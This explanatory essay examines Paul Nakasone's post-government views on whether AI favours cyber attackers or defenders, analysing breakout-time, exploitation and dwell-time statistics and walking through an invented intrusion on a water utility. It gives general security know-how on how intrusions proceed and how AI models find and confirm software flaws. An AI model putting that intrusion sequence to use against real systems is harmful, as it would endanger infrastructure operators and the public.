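# Paul Nakasone on AI in Cyber Attack and Defence Since Leaving Government

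## Nakasone's background and the basic concepts

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from May 2018 to February 2024. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while Cyber Command is the military command for operations on computer networks. Since leaving, he has spoken often about how artificial intelligence changes the contest between people who break into computer systems and people who defend them. His view of which side gains has shifted over time. His main remedy is persistent defence, which means improving code and defences all the time instead of after each incident. He has set out these views in talks and interviews for different audiences over more than two years, not in a systematic work.

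### Career and interests

The joint post put one officer in charge of American cyber attack, cyber defence and signals intelligence, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The story reported that Nakasone had announced an AI Security Center inside the NSA on 28 September 2023. An agency study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major security problem, and the centre was meant to turn foreign intelligence into guidelines and evaluation methods for the military, the spy agencies and their suppliers. Nakasone said that AI assisted his staff but that decisions would stay with "humans in the loop". The phrase means that a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect.

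OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appointed him to its board in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) said he would contribute to its work on using AI to detect and respond to attacks, which would likely benefit hospitals, schools and banks. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which at first could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee became independent that September and could now delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it would keep its powers through the company's restructuring, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said the committee's remit covered safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Nakasone told reporters in September 2024 that the committee had done "a lot of work" before the release of the o1 reasoning model (The Record, *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt, deliberations at OpenAI*,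 2024). He therefore probably knows more about unreleased models than most retired officials do.

In a March 2025 interview with The Record, *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, Nakasone said he had no relationship with the government and was in a cooling-off period. Asked what he had seen of adversaries using AI, he cited the Wall Street Journal and other media. He also described a "portfolio approach to life". He spent about half his time at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he is founding director of the Institute of National Security, and the rest on OpenAI, public speaking and consulting. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) adds that he is a research professor and adviser to the chancellor.

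Nakasone's business work has grown since he left the army. In 2024 he became a strategic adviser to Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reported that he would assess its investments and support the companies it backs. That December he joined the board of one of those companies, WitnessAI, which Ballistic had incubated, according to Axios (2024). WitnessAI sells tools that let a company control what data its staff enter into AI systems. He also advises the board of Accrete, an AI company that works against hostile influence campaigns. In August 2026 he launched his own firm, the Nakasone Group, which offers "private cyber defense" among other services. ExecutiveBiz's *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm* (2026) lists corporations and prominent families among its intended clients.

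He therefore has a stake in companies that sell AI and in others that sell protection from its risks. That is a good reason to want outside evidence when he makes a claim that would help them, such as that AI strengthens defenders or that America must stay ahead, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because alarm about AI-driven attacks helps sell protection and confidence in AI-driven defence helps sell models. Some of his views also predate these interests. He was warning that the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted" more than eight months before he joined OpenAI's board.

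### One intrusion, step by step

Most of his claims concern the speed of particular stages in a break-in. The following invented case illustrates these stages.

Suppose a water company's engineers work from home through a remote-access server. The program on that server contains a mistake that lets anyone who types a certain string of characters into the login page run commands on the machine. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The program's maker doesn't know about it and has no fix, which makes it a *zero-day*. An intruder who has found the flaw writes a short script that sends the string and opens a connection back to the intruder's computer. The script is an *exploit*, the code or technique that turns a vulnerability into access or damage.

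*Breakout time* is the time between an intruder's first access to one machine and their move to another in the same network. Suppose the intruder runs the script at 2:10 a.m. and gets into the server. That machine alone is of little use, but an administrator once saved a password there, and at 2:50 the intruder uses it to log in to a second machine, where the company keeps its files. The breakout time is 40 minutes. The company could have stopped the intrusion during that time by unplugging one server, but now it has to search the whole network.

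Over the next few weeks the intruder maps the network, copies customer records and finds the computer staff use to run the pumps. In April the software's maker learns of the flaw and issues a *patch*, a change that removes it. The company installs the patch ten days later. This keeps others from getting in through the flaw, but the intruder still has access because he or she now logs in with a real password. In August someone notices a login at an odd hour. The *dwell time*, the time between an intrusion and its detection, is five months.

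Two reports of Nakasone's talks use "dwell time" for figures that measure breakout time: Otto (2026), *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, and Fitzgerald (2026), *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone*. The terms are easy to confuse, but a short breakout time is bad for the defender, while a short dwell time is good.

Nakasone described a similar sequence in The Record's *Nakasone on exploding pagers, life after the NSA*, from late 2024. While defenders gather information, he said, intruders establish a beachhead, move laterally, learn what is in the network and start to take things out. The invented intruder could stop at theft or switch off the pumps. It could also wait, as Nakasone says Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group in American infrastructure, is doing. In the March 2025 interview, he argued that a water network holds no intelligence worth stealing, so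 the only sensible reason to be there is to cause havoc in some later crisis. He contrasted Volt Typhoon with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which broke into telecommunications companies to spy.

So far a person has directed every step. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Given the goal of reaching the pump controls, an agent would examine the network, try the saved password and look for another route if one was blocked, without waiting for its operator. The water company could use its own agent to watch for this kind of attack.

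### Persistent engagement and the case for more offence

Under Nakasone, Cyber Command adopted an approach to intrusions like this that it called *persistent engagement*, which means acting against adversaries continuously and outside American networks instead of waiting for attacks. The doctrine grew partly out of the 2016 presidential election. Nakasone has called the defence of that election "totally insufficient", The Record reported. He says the government knew what foreign actors were doing at the time but didn't share it.

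The command then gained new authorities. Nakasone named two in The Record's *Nakasone says all the news about influence campaigns ahead of Election Day*: a 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, and a provision in the 2019 defence bill that treated cyber operations as a traditional military activity. These allowed the command to disrupt Iranian and Russian hackers abroad. It also sent "hunt forward" teams to allied countries to search their networks for hostile code. In Ukraine, American and Ukrainian teams found more than 90 pieces of malicious code before the Russian invasion of 2022. According to Defense One (2024), analysts proposed sharing findings from such hunts with private companies as well as intelligence officials.

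Since leaving government, Nakasone has argued that the United States should conduct more offensive operations. He said so on 22 February 2025 at DistrictCon, a security conference in Washington, where he described the country in a speech as "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace. Members of the Trump administration and of both parties in Congress were calling for more aggression, and he told reporters that he agreed. CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind* quotes him as saying "We need to do more of that, certainly," and then adding, "It's not just the only thing we need." His top priority in the speech was hiring talented people. A month later he told The Record that persistent engagement was "more than just offensive cyber" and included the courts, private companies and allies.

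Nakasone's argument assumes that operations abroad lead to fewer or milder intrusions at home, though he doesn't spell this out in these interviews. His best evidence is the run of elections from 2018 to 2022, which he calls safe and secure. This is suggestive, but agencies and companies also began to share far more information in those years, and nobody can say how much of the result came from offensive operations. The malware in Ukraine is firmer evidence, though it supports hunting rather than striking. His own account of China counts against the assumption, since he says China pulled ahead of every other adversary during his six years in command, when persistent engagement was in force. He might answer that the United States did too little of it, since he thinks the country has "lost a bit of that dynamism". That may be right, but showing it would require operational records that remain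 secret.

Objections in Congress have been more practical. By January 2026 members were debating a more offensive policy, which one participant defended by saying that "because we absorb, they keep escalating." Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat, replied that Cyber Command and the NSA had both lost staff over the previous year, and that the civilian cyber agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its people since the start of 2025. Medill on the Hill (2026) reported the exchange. Nakasone could accept Thompson's point, given what he says about talent. Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director, takes a position close to Nakasone's on the podcast Cyber Focus, arguing that resilience at home and consequences for attackers have to work together.

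Policy has since moved in the direction Nakasone wanted and gone further. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of August 2026 ordered a programme that lets authorised private firms conduct cyber operations under federal control. That May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to make AI models available on classified systems. More offensive operations could now mean more business for OpenAI, where Nakasone sits on the board, although he made his case at DistrictCon more than a year before those agreements.

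### The dispute over thresholds

Nakasone disagrees with his predecessor, Mike Rogers, about how severe an attack must be before the United States responds. Both men spoke on a panel at the RSA Conference (RSAC) in San Francisco on 24 March 2026, with Keith Alexander and Tim Haugh, two other former heads of the NSA and Cyber Command. The moderator was Ted Schlein, a co-founder of Ballistic Ventures, the firm that Nakasone advises. The fullest account of the panel is Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026).

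Rogers wanted Congress to write into law that a certain cost of damage, a certain repair time or a loss of life would trigger an official response. He argued that the country otherwise has no clear standard for when to act. Nakasone thought this was a mistake. When asked where the threshold for a military response lies, he answered, "whatever the President says it is." He said the president and the National Security Council need flexibility, and that a published threshold would show adversaries how far they could go without consequence.

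The water company example supports his argument. For five months the intruder breaks nothing and hurts nobody, so the case would score close to zero on damage and loss of life, even though someone hostile can now reach the pumps. A law built on Rogers's triggers would not cover the kind of intrusion that worries Nakasone most. But the roadmap argument assumes that adversaries would read the line as permission for everything beneath it. Congress could require the government to respond above a line and leave the president free to act below it, where persistent engagement mostly operates.

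The president already has the discretion that Nakasone defends, yet Rogers told the same audience that "we have not achieved deterrence", as quoted in Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming ‘numb’ to cyber threats* (2026). Nakasone himself said there that the country was "out of balance" in keeping up with its adversaries. His case therefore rests more on the danger of fixed lines than on any success of flexible ones. Alexander looked for a middle way in a law requiring companies to report intrusions to CISA, so that a warning from one network reaches the others in time. That would help whichever of the two is right about red lines, but it would not settle their disagreement.

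### Where his views are on record

The best sources are the two interviews that Dina Temple-Raston conducted for The Record's podcast *Click Here*, because they print Nakasone's answers at length, including his hesitations. Press reports of conference talks give only a few sentences each, chosen by a reporter. Some early reports, such as Government Executive's *Former NSA head feels ‘really good’ about election security come November* (2024), deal mainly with elections. *Ex-NSA Chief Paul Nakasone Has a Warning for the Tech World* covers his conversation at the hacker conference DEF CON.

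Summaries by event and podcast hosts need the most caution. Fitzgerald's account of the Secureframe summit, for example, appeared on the blog of the company that held the event. Other summaries accompany podcasts: DLA Piper's *National Security in the Cyber Age* (2024), NatSec Tech's *Paul Nakasone on the Impacts of Cyber Attacks on National Security* (2024), Vanderbilt University's *Ret. Gen. Paul Nakasone* (2025), State Secrets' *What We Must Get Right In Cyber* (2026) and an episode from War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

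| Date | Venue | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Industry event | Press report, Government Executive |
| 24 July 2024 (published) | Law firm podcast, with Richard Burr | Host's summary, DLA Piper |
| 18 September 2024 | Press round table, Vanderbilt University | Press report, The Record |
| Late October 2024 | *Click Here* podcast, Washington | Full interview in two parts, The Record |
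| 30 October 2024 (published) | NatSec Tech podcast | Host's summary, NatSec Tech |
| 22 February 2025 | DistrictCon, Washington | Press report, CyberScoop |
| March 2025 | *Click Here* podcast | Full interview, The Record |
| 24 March 2025 | US Army War College podcast | Host's summary, War Room |
| 25 June 2025 (published) | *Quantum Potential* podcast | Host's summary, Vanderbilt University |
| August 2025 | DEF CON, Las Vegas, with Jeff Moss | Press report, *Ex-NSA Chief Paul Nakasone Has a Warning for the Tech World* |
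| 9 February 2026 (published) | State Secrets podcast | Host's summary, State Secrets |
| 24 March 2026 | RSAC, San Francisco | Press reports, Broadband Breakfast and Defense One |
| 12 May 2026 (published) | Secureframe summit | Host's summary, Fitzgerald |
| 6 October 2026 | VulnCheck's ThreatCon1 | Press report, Otto |

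## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The *offence-defence balance* compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or contain attacks. Attackers have traditionally had the easier job, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to protect every machine and account. AI changes the work on both sides. If it halves the effort of both breaking in and keeping intruders out, the balance may hardly move. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, the net advantage is "not predetermined" and varies from tool to tool. It is also hard to measure. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend. Nakasone's answers, and those of people who disagree with him, are therefore judgements.

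### How his answer changed

When Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024, he was "convinced" that AI would be a powerful offensive tool, he later told The Record. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he had left office worried about AI-generated deepfakes and Chinese election meddling, but by October called both "nonissues". He also said that adversaries' use of ChatGPT was having no impact. Shortly before the election, he told The Record he was pleasantly surprised that AI platforms had been "really good at defense".

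He was less sure in March 2025, when he told The Record that "the jury's out" on whether AI would mainly help defence or offence. He said that AI's defensive capabilities had been much better than its offensive ones during the elections, and that offence is hard in general because so many variables affect it. But he thought AI agents might overcome some of that difficulty. This is probably his most careful answer, since he gives a reason to favour defence and identifies the development that could reverse its advantage.

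Nakasone's tone was more urgent in 2026. Early that year Axios reported his call for persistent defence. In May he told the Secureframe summit that "our adversaries are ahead of where we're at today" and that the country had to catch up, according to Fitzgerald. He also saw an opportunity for defenders to use language models to test their networks for weaknesses. But on 6 October he described adversaries as the ones behind, saying there was a "defender's window" because they "haven't caught up" in using AI, as Otto reported.

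Some of the shift in Nakasone's view is reasonable, because the AI of 2024 mostly helped propagandists write, while the models of 2026 can find serious flaws in software. But he hasn't explained why his answer changed, and the evidence behind his more hopeful remarks in 2024 and 2025 came from elections.

### What the 2024 elections can show

In his pre-election interview with The Record, Nakasone credited OpenAI and Anthropic with spotting behaviour that looked like foreign influence or interference and cancelling the accounts behind it. That worked because the operatives were using the companies' own products. An AI company can look for patterns in its users' requests and close an account in seconds.

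A water company can't see what an intruder is doing on the intruder's own computer, and an intruder who runs a downloaded model has no account for anyone to cancel. The company can watch its own network, but there the intruder may look like a member of staff. Nakasone told The Record in March 2025 that it is "very, very hard" to detect someone who has stolen passwords. Missing one intruder is also more serious than an AI company missing a few fake accounts, because the water company may lose control of its pumps, while the fake accounts expose some voters to extra propaganda.

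The weak influence campaigns of 2024 also have explanations that have little to do with AI, and Nakasone gave two. He told reporters that October that meddling in the presidential race was "too high a risk" for China's leaders, according to The Washington Times. He also told The Record that Chinese influence operators stick out because they don't understand how Americans think and talk, so their messages look "contrived". If some attackers were holding back and others were clumsy, we can't infer much from the result about how good the defence was.

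In *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal International Security, Maschmeyer argues that AI helps defence more because offence needs creative deception, which models do poorly, while defence needs pattern recognition, which they do well. This argument could apply to both elections and intrusions, since it implies that spotting a propaganda account and spotting an intruder are similar tasks. Nakasone made a similar point in late 2024, when he told The Record that AI makes it much more possible to identify "anything that's different in the environment".

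The claim about deception looks weaker in 2026. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them. Trial and error can apparently replace a good deal of creativity. Some intrusions need hardly any deception. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman recounts how AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials leaked online.

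So the elections support the fairly narrow claim that AI companies can catch adversaries who misuse models the companies host. Catching misuse also helps against hackers, but only while they keep using those models.

### The defender's window

Nakasone's October argument doesn't depend on the elections. His published remark is only a sentence long, however, and it needs several premises to support the conclusion that defenders should hurry:

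1. Adversaries have not yet used AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure and other sensitive organisations. Nakasone says this directly.
2. They will use it before long. He implies this by calling the advantage a window.
3. Defenders can use AI to make those systems safer before then. This premise is supplied, though it fits his remarks about AI and defence.
4. The improvements will still protect the systems once adversaries catch up. This is also supplied.

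The phrase was already in use when he spoke. More than 100 companies and organisations wrote in OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", and urged people to use the "defenders' window". *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and the security firm CrowdStrike among the signatories. About a week later, OpenAI counted more than 150 signatories in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which announced a programme to give defenders AI tools. Nakasone may have reached the same view independently, but he sits on OpenAI's board and his remark repeats a position the company was already promoting, so it adds little evidence that the window exists.

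The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. If patching a system would disrupt an essential service, they recommend protecting it in other ways. They ask security companies to test defences continuously against the most capable AI and to help infrastructure operators install the tools. They want governments to pay for defence at services that lack staff or money, share intelligence and "impose costs on attackers", which is close to what Nakasone has long argued. They also want AI companies to provide model access, funding and training, and to make AI agents traceable. The letter contains no sums or deadlines. Several signatories sell the products they recommend, although so do most organisations that know how to build them.

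The evidence on how much adversaries already use AI is mixed, but it mostly fits Nakasone's premise. Geller (2026), in *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, reported in September that government and industry leaders still considered simple attacks far more consequential than anything AI was doing. GAO also describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack, and reportedly got into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The attack used AI, but came nowhere near the limit of what the technology can do. However, a skilled state group would try to hide its best work, so defenders could be underestimating what such groups do with AI.

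Few of the sources doubt that adversaries will catch up, and those that estimate when expect it soon. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to be widely available within the year, even if AI companies tried to restrict them, and noted that the statement cites no classified evidence. Brockman gives a more specific reason, which is that other companies have published models that anyone can download and that were only a few months behind, after OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in the year. If Brockman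 is right, much of the time before adversaries catch up may have passed when Nakasone spoke in October.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is that defenders can make good use of those months. Brockman asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. That is impressive, but he owns the site and could approve each change himself, and no essential service such as water depends on it. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that testing and installing fixes in larger organisations "can take weeks or months".

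A test on US government networks offers evidence for both sides. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd. The tool, used in an exercise, was Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations. But an unnamed US official said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against reading the line literally and thought the result surely depended on other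 tools and very particular conditions.

Even the modest version supports the idea of a window, because the government found these flaws with a model that its adversaries did not officially have. It also suggests that an adversary with a similar model could quickly find flaws in some of the country's best-protected networks. In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". The NSA declined to comment on the test, and neither account gives the number of flaws the agency has fixed.

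The premise that the improvements will last receives the least attention. If old software contains a fixed stock of flaws, a concentrated round of repairs could remove most of the dangerous ones. But a defender who makes only one such effort will soon fall behind again if every new model finds flaws that the previous one missed. Brockman hopes for more permanent gains from models that write very secure code and from mathematical proofs that a program is secure. Nakasone's persistent defence suits the second case better because it involves repairs that never end. It is arguably a better guide to action than the image of a window, which suggests that defenders could finish.

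### Attackers first, defenders later

Nakasone thinks that defenders have an advantage now, but that attackers will erode it. The experts convened by the National Academies expect AI to help attackers first and think it may help defenders more in the long run.

They argue that AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others. An attacker can use a model to search for a flaw, write an exploit or draft a deceptive email, and each task then takes fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check whether an alert is real, coordinate teams and change systems that people are using. AI can do parts of this faster, but somebody still has to decide, for example, when a hospital's records can go offline.

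The long-run case for defenders is that only they have a full view of their own network. The National Academies experts imagine AI systems that continuously check settings, find and patch flaws and watch for intruders, all using the same up-to-date picture of the network, which an outsider would find hard to copy. This is very close to what Nakasone means by persistent defence, although the experts say it will take investment, better measurement and new incentives, and they give no date for it. Their consultation also makes no formal findings or recommendations.

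The allied agencies similarly wrote in the NSA statement that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Most of their advice would have made sense ten years ago: disconnecting what needn't be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting who has access and rehearsing for a breach.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Nakasone's window makes most sense as a claim about who is using the best AI, and some defenders did get it first. The consultation is mainly about who can turn AI into results sooner. The National Academies experts accept that restricting access to leading models might give defenders time, though they doubt the restrictions would last. A bank with early access and hundreds of engineers could do a lot with a few months' lead, but a small water company might not manage to install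 the tools. For much of America's critical infrastructure, the experts' order seems more plausible than Nakasone's, and the signatories of the August letter partly concede this by asking for hands-on help for operators with limited budgets.

### Ahead and behind at the same time

Nakasone's two statements from 2026 can both be true, because China could easily hold a strong position inside American networks while using only part of what AI offers. In May, "ahead" referred largely to access, while in October he was talking about how fully adversaries use AI. His May comments were about China and Volt Typhoon. According to Fitzgerald, he said the United States had known about Volt Typhoon for more than three years without removing most of it from critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reported that he had made a similar point in February 2025, when he called the United States "increasingly behind"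 and cited telecommunications breaches, ransomware and networks that Americans could not secure.

The distinction isn't entirely clear. In the May talk Nakasone also said AI was helping all adversaries attack faster and at greater scale, so he evidently thought they were already using it to some extent.

Together, the two claims are also less encouraging than the October remark alone. A water company could spend the whole window patching its software and still have an intruder who logs in with a real password and could then use better AI from the inside. Defenders would have to search for existing intruders while they fix flaws. In March 2025 Nakasone told The Record that businesses need almost six months on average to find an intrusion and another two to remove it, which is probably longer than the lead of a few months that Brockman describes.

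## Faster intrusions and automated discovery of software flaws

Nakasone's case for urgency rests largely on the speed of intrusions. According to Fitzgerald, he told the Secureframe summit in May 2026 that the average breakout time was "about 9 hours and some odd minutes" when he took command in 2018 and "less than a minute" when he left in 2024. In October he made a milder comparison. Citing CrowdStrike, he said intruders needed hours to move through a network in 2018, and Otto gives the 2025 average as 29 minutes. According to both reports, he attributed the drop to AI.

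### An average compared with a record

The May comparison is wrong because it compares an average with a single fastest case. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that criminals took 48 minutes on average to break out in 2024. The fastest case took 51 seconds, which is presumably the source of "less than a minute". Around the time Nakasone left office, CrowdStrike (2024) reported an average of 62 minutes and a fastest case of just over two minutes.

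His 2018 figure is accurate, but it describes the slowest attackers. CrowdStrike (2019) found that criminals averaged 9 hours and 42 minutes that year, while Chinese state hackers averaged about four hours and Russian ones less than 19 minutes. Russian state hackers in 2018 were already faster than the average criminal in 2025.

Average breakout time also depends on the mix of attackers, so it can change a lot even if no attacker speeds up or slows down. The average for all groups rose from 1 hour 58 minutes in 2017 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* (2019). A CrowdStrike vice president suggested that slower groups were carrying out more of the intrusions.

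Still, the figures for criminals show a steep fall in average breakout time. The averages for 2021 and 2022 come from CrowdStrike, and those for 2025 come from CrowdStrike (2026). The 2019 and 2020 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021), which doesn't separate criminals from other attackers.

| Year of intrusions | Average breakout time | Fastest case | Source |
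|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 h 42 min | – | CrowdStrike |
| 2019 | about 9 h | – | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | – | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2021 | 98 min | – | CrowdStrike |
| 2022 | 84 min | – | CrowdStrike |
| 2023 | 62 min | 2 min 7 s | CrowdStrike |
| 2024 | 48 min | 51 s | CrowdStrike |
| 2025 | 29 min | 27 s | CrowdStrike |

Measured by each year's average, criminals became about 12 times faster between 2018 and 2024, and 20 times faster by 2025. Nakasone's May figures imply they became more than 500 times faster by 2024.

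### How much of the fall AI explains

Most of the fall in criminals' average breakout time happened before AI could have done much to cause it. The average fell by roughly 553 minutes between 2018 and 2025, and about 498 minutes of that fall, or 90%, had happened by the end of 2022, when the average was 84 minutes. ChatGPT had only appeared that November, and Nakasone told The Record that its early answers resembled those of a "very mediocre high school student".

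Counting the minutes saved slightly understates the effect AI may have had, since an attacker who needs only 84 minutes can't save another 498. Proportionally, criminals became about seven times faster up to 2022 and three times faster afterwards, so the recent change is substantial but still the smaller of the two.

The older explanations are fairly mundane. In 2021 a CrowdStrike executive told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers could easily get malware for each stage of an attack, while many defenders relied on outdated antivirus software and overworked staff. Criminals have also divided up the work. One group often breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to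 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, which takes planning but doesn't require AI.

Stolen passwords also help attackers. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) reports that 82% of the attacks CrowdStrike detected in 2025 involved no malware. Attackers increasingly tricked people into giving them access, then used real accounts and the victim's software.

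Part of the fall could reflect better defence. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) explains that the company calculated its averages from intrusions in which it saw the attacker move to another machine. If defenders get better at catching slow intruders on the first machine, those cases drop out and the average falls, even if no attacker has become faster. It's hard to know how large this effect is without data on the intrusions that defenders stopped.

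CrowdStrike credits AI for the latest drop, from 48 minutes to 29. It describes a criminal group that used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster, and says activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% in 2025. But that percentage measures how active these attackers were, not how much time AI saved them. Kutscher is more sceptical, because Mandiant's investigators saw malware that queried language models while it was running but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Both companies sell security products, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain why they disagree. AI probably contributed to the drop, but neither company has shown how much. Nakasone is right that defenders have far less time than in 2018, but he is wrong to attribute the whole change to AI.

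### The 1-10-60 rule

Whatever the cause, intrusions are now too fast for the 1-10-60 rule, a standard that many security teams used. CrowdStrike promoted the rule as a way to stop intruders before they move beyond the first machine. In October, Nakasone described it as one minute to recognise that something has happened, ten minutes to decide what to do and 60 minutes to do it, and said, "We're well past that."

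In the water company example, the intruder got into the remote-access server at 2:10 a.m. If the three steps follow one another, the company notices at 2:11, has a plan by 2:21 and finishes at 3:21, after 71 minutes. An intruder who needs nine hours to reach a second machine gets there at 11:10, almost eight hours after the company has finished. With a breakout time of 29 minutes, the intruder reaches the second machine at 2:39, 42 minutes before the company finishes.

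By this measure, the rule stopped working against the average criminal in 2023, when breakout time fell to 62 minutes. It was never reliable against the fastest state hackers, as CrowdStrike acknowledged when it warned that Russian intruders might break out before a company finished responding.

The rule fails mainly because of its last step. At 2:21 the company still has 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to disconnect one server if the person on duty has permission. The full clean-up can wait until morning. A company could therefore survive an average intrusion by deciding in advance which machines staff may disconnect without asking anyone. But in the fastest case of 2025, the intruder moved on after 27 seconds, and only an automatic response could have stopped that.

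### Five days to exploit a flaw

Nakasone told The Record in March 2025 that adversaries could now exploit the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes on Patch Tuesday, its monthly release day, within five days. He did not name a source for the figure.

The number probably comes from Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found an average time to exploit of five days for 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. The study covered 138 flaws in many companies' products, not just Microsoft's. Attackers first exploited 97 of them as zero-days and the other 41 after a patch came out.

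For those 41, defenders usually had longer than Nakasone suggested. Attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. A company that installed every patch within a week would have been in time for about 70% of them, but quick patching would not have stopped the first attacks on the other 97 flaws. His figure therefore overstated the urgency of patched flaws in 2023 and left out the larger problem of flaws without a patch.

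Newer data are worse for defenders. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws a week before the patch on average. Patching can still help, because that average can include flaws exploited only after their patches. If attackers exploit one flaw 24 days before its patch and another ten days after, the mean is minus seven days, but defenders still have ten days to patch the second.

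Those ten days may also be shrinking. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported on flaws with a published proof of concept, which is code that shows how to exploit a flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of these flaws came within 48 hours of the code's release. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes React2Shell, a serious flaw in software that runs many websites. Developers announced the flaw and released patches on 3 December 2025. Exploit code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. In the first four days, CrowdStrike investigated signs of attack at more than 80 organisations.

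The 88% covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited. Mandiant found no known exploitation for 72% of the 2023 flaws that had a public exploit or proof of concept. A company with few staff can reasonably leave most patches for later if it can tell which ones are urgent. The water company in the example took ten days to install its patch, which would be far too slow for a flaw like React2Shell.

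### Eight months to find and remove an intruder

In the same interview, Nakasone said it takes almost six months to find an intruder and two more to remove one. These figures are close to those in IBM's annual study of data breaches. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's latest averages as 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, so the most likely source is an earlier edition of the study.

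Mandiant's numbers are very different. Kutscher reports a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Part of the gap may come from the choice of average. If nine companies find an intruder in two weeks and a tenth takes five years, the median is two weeks but the mean is over six months. The two firms also study different sets of incidents.

The longer estimate is closer for the intrusions that worry Nakasone most. Mandiant's median stay for espionage intruders was 122 days, and some who hid in network equipment stayed for nearly 400. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how the break-in happened.

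Nakasone's speed figures are less relevant to his fears about China than to ransomware. Criminals who want a ransom benefit from moving fast, but a group that wants to stay inside a water utility's network until a crisis has good reason to move slowly and avoid attention. A company could cut its response time to ten minutes and still miss that group for months. To find it, the company would do better to keep logs for longer and check the routers and remote-access devices that ordinary security software doesn't cover.

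### How AI finds flaws, and why fixing them takes longer

AI could also shorten the work that comes before an intrusion. To find the flaw in the water company's login page, a model searches the program's code for places where text from a stranger reaches sensitive functions. It finds that the login page passes whatever people type to a part of the program that can run commands. At this stage it is only a possible flaw, and many of the possible flaws that models report turn out not to be real.

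To confirm the flaw, the model runs a private copy of the program, enters a suitable string and checks whether a harmless test command runs. If the command doesn't run, the model can revise its guess and try again, hundreds of times. This kind of testing has always been possible, but it used to need a skilled person to decide what to try next. Once the test succeeds, the model can write a patch that makes the program treat the input only as text, then repeat the test to check that the command no longer runs.

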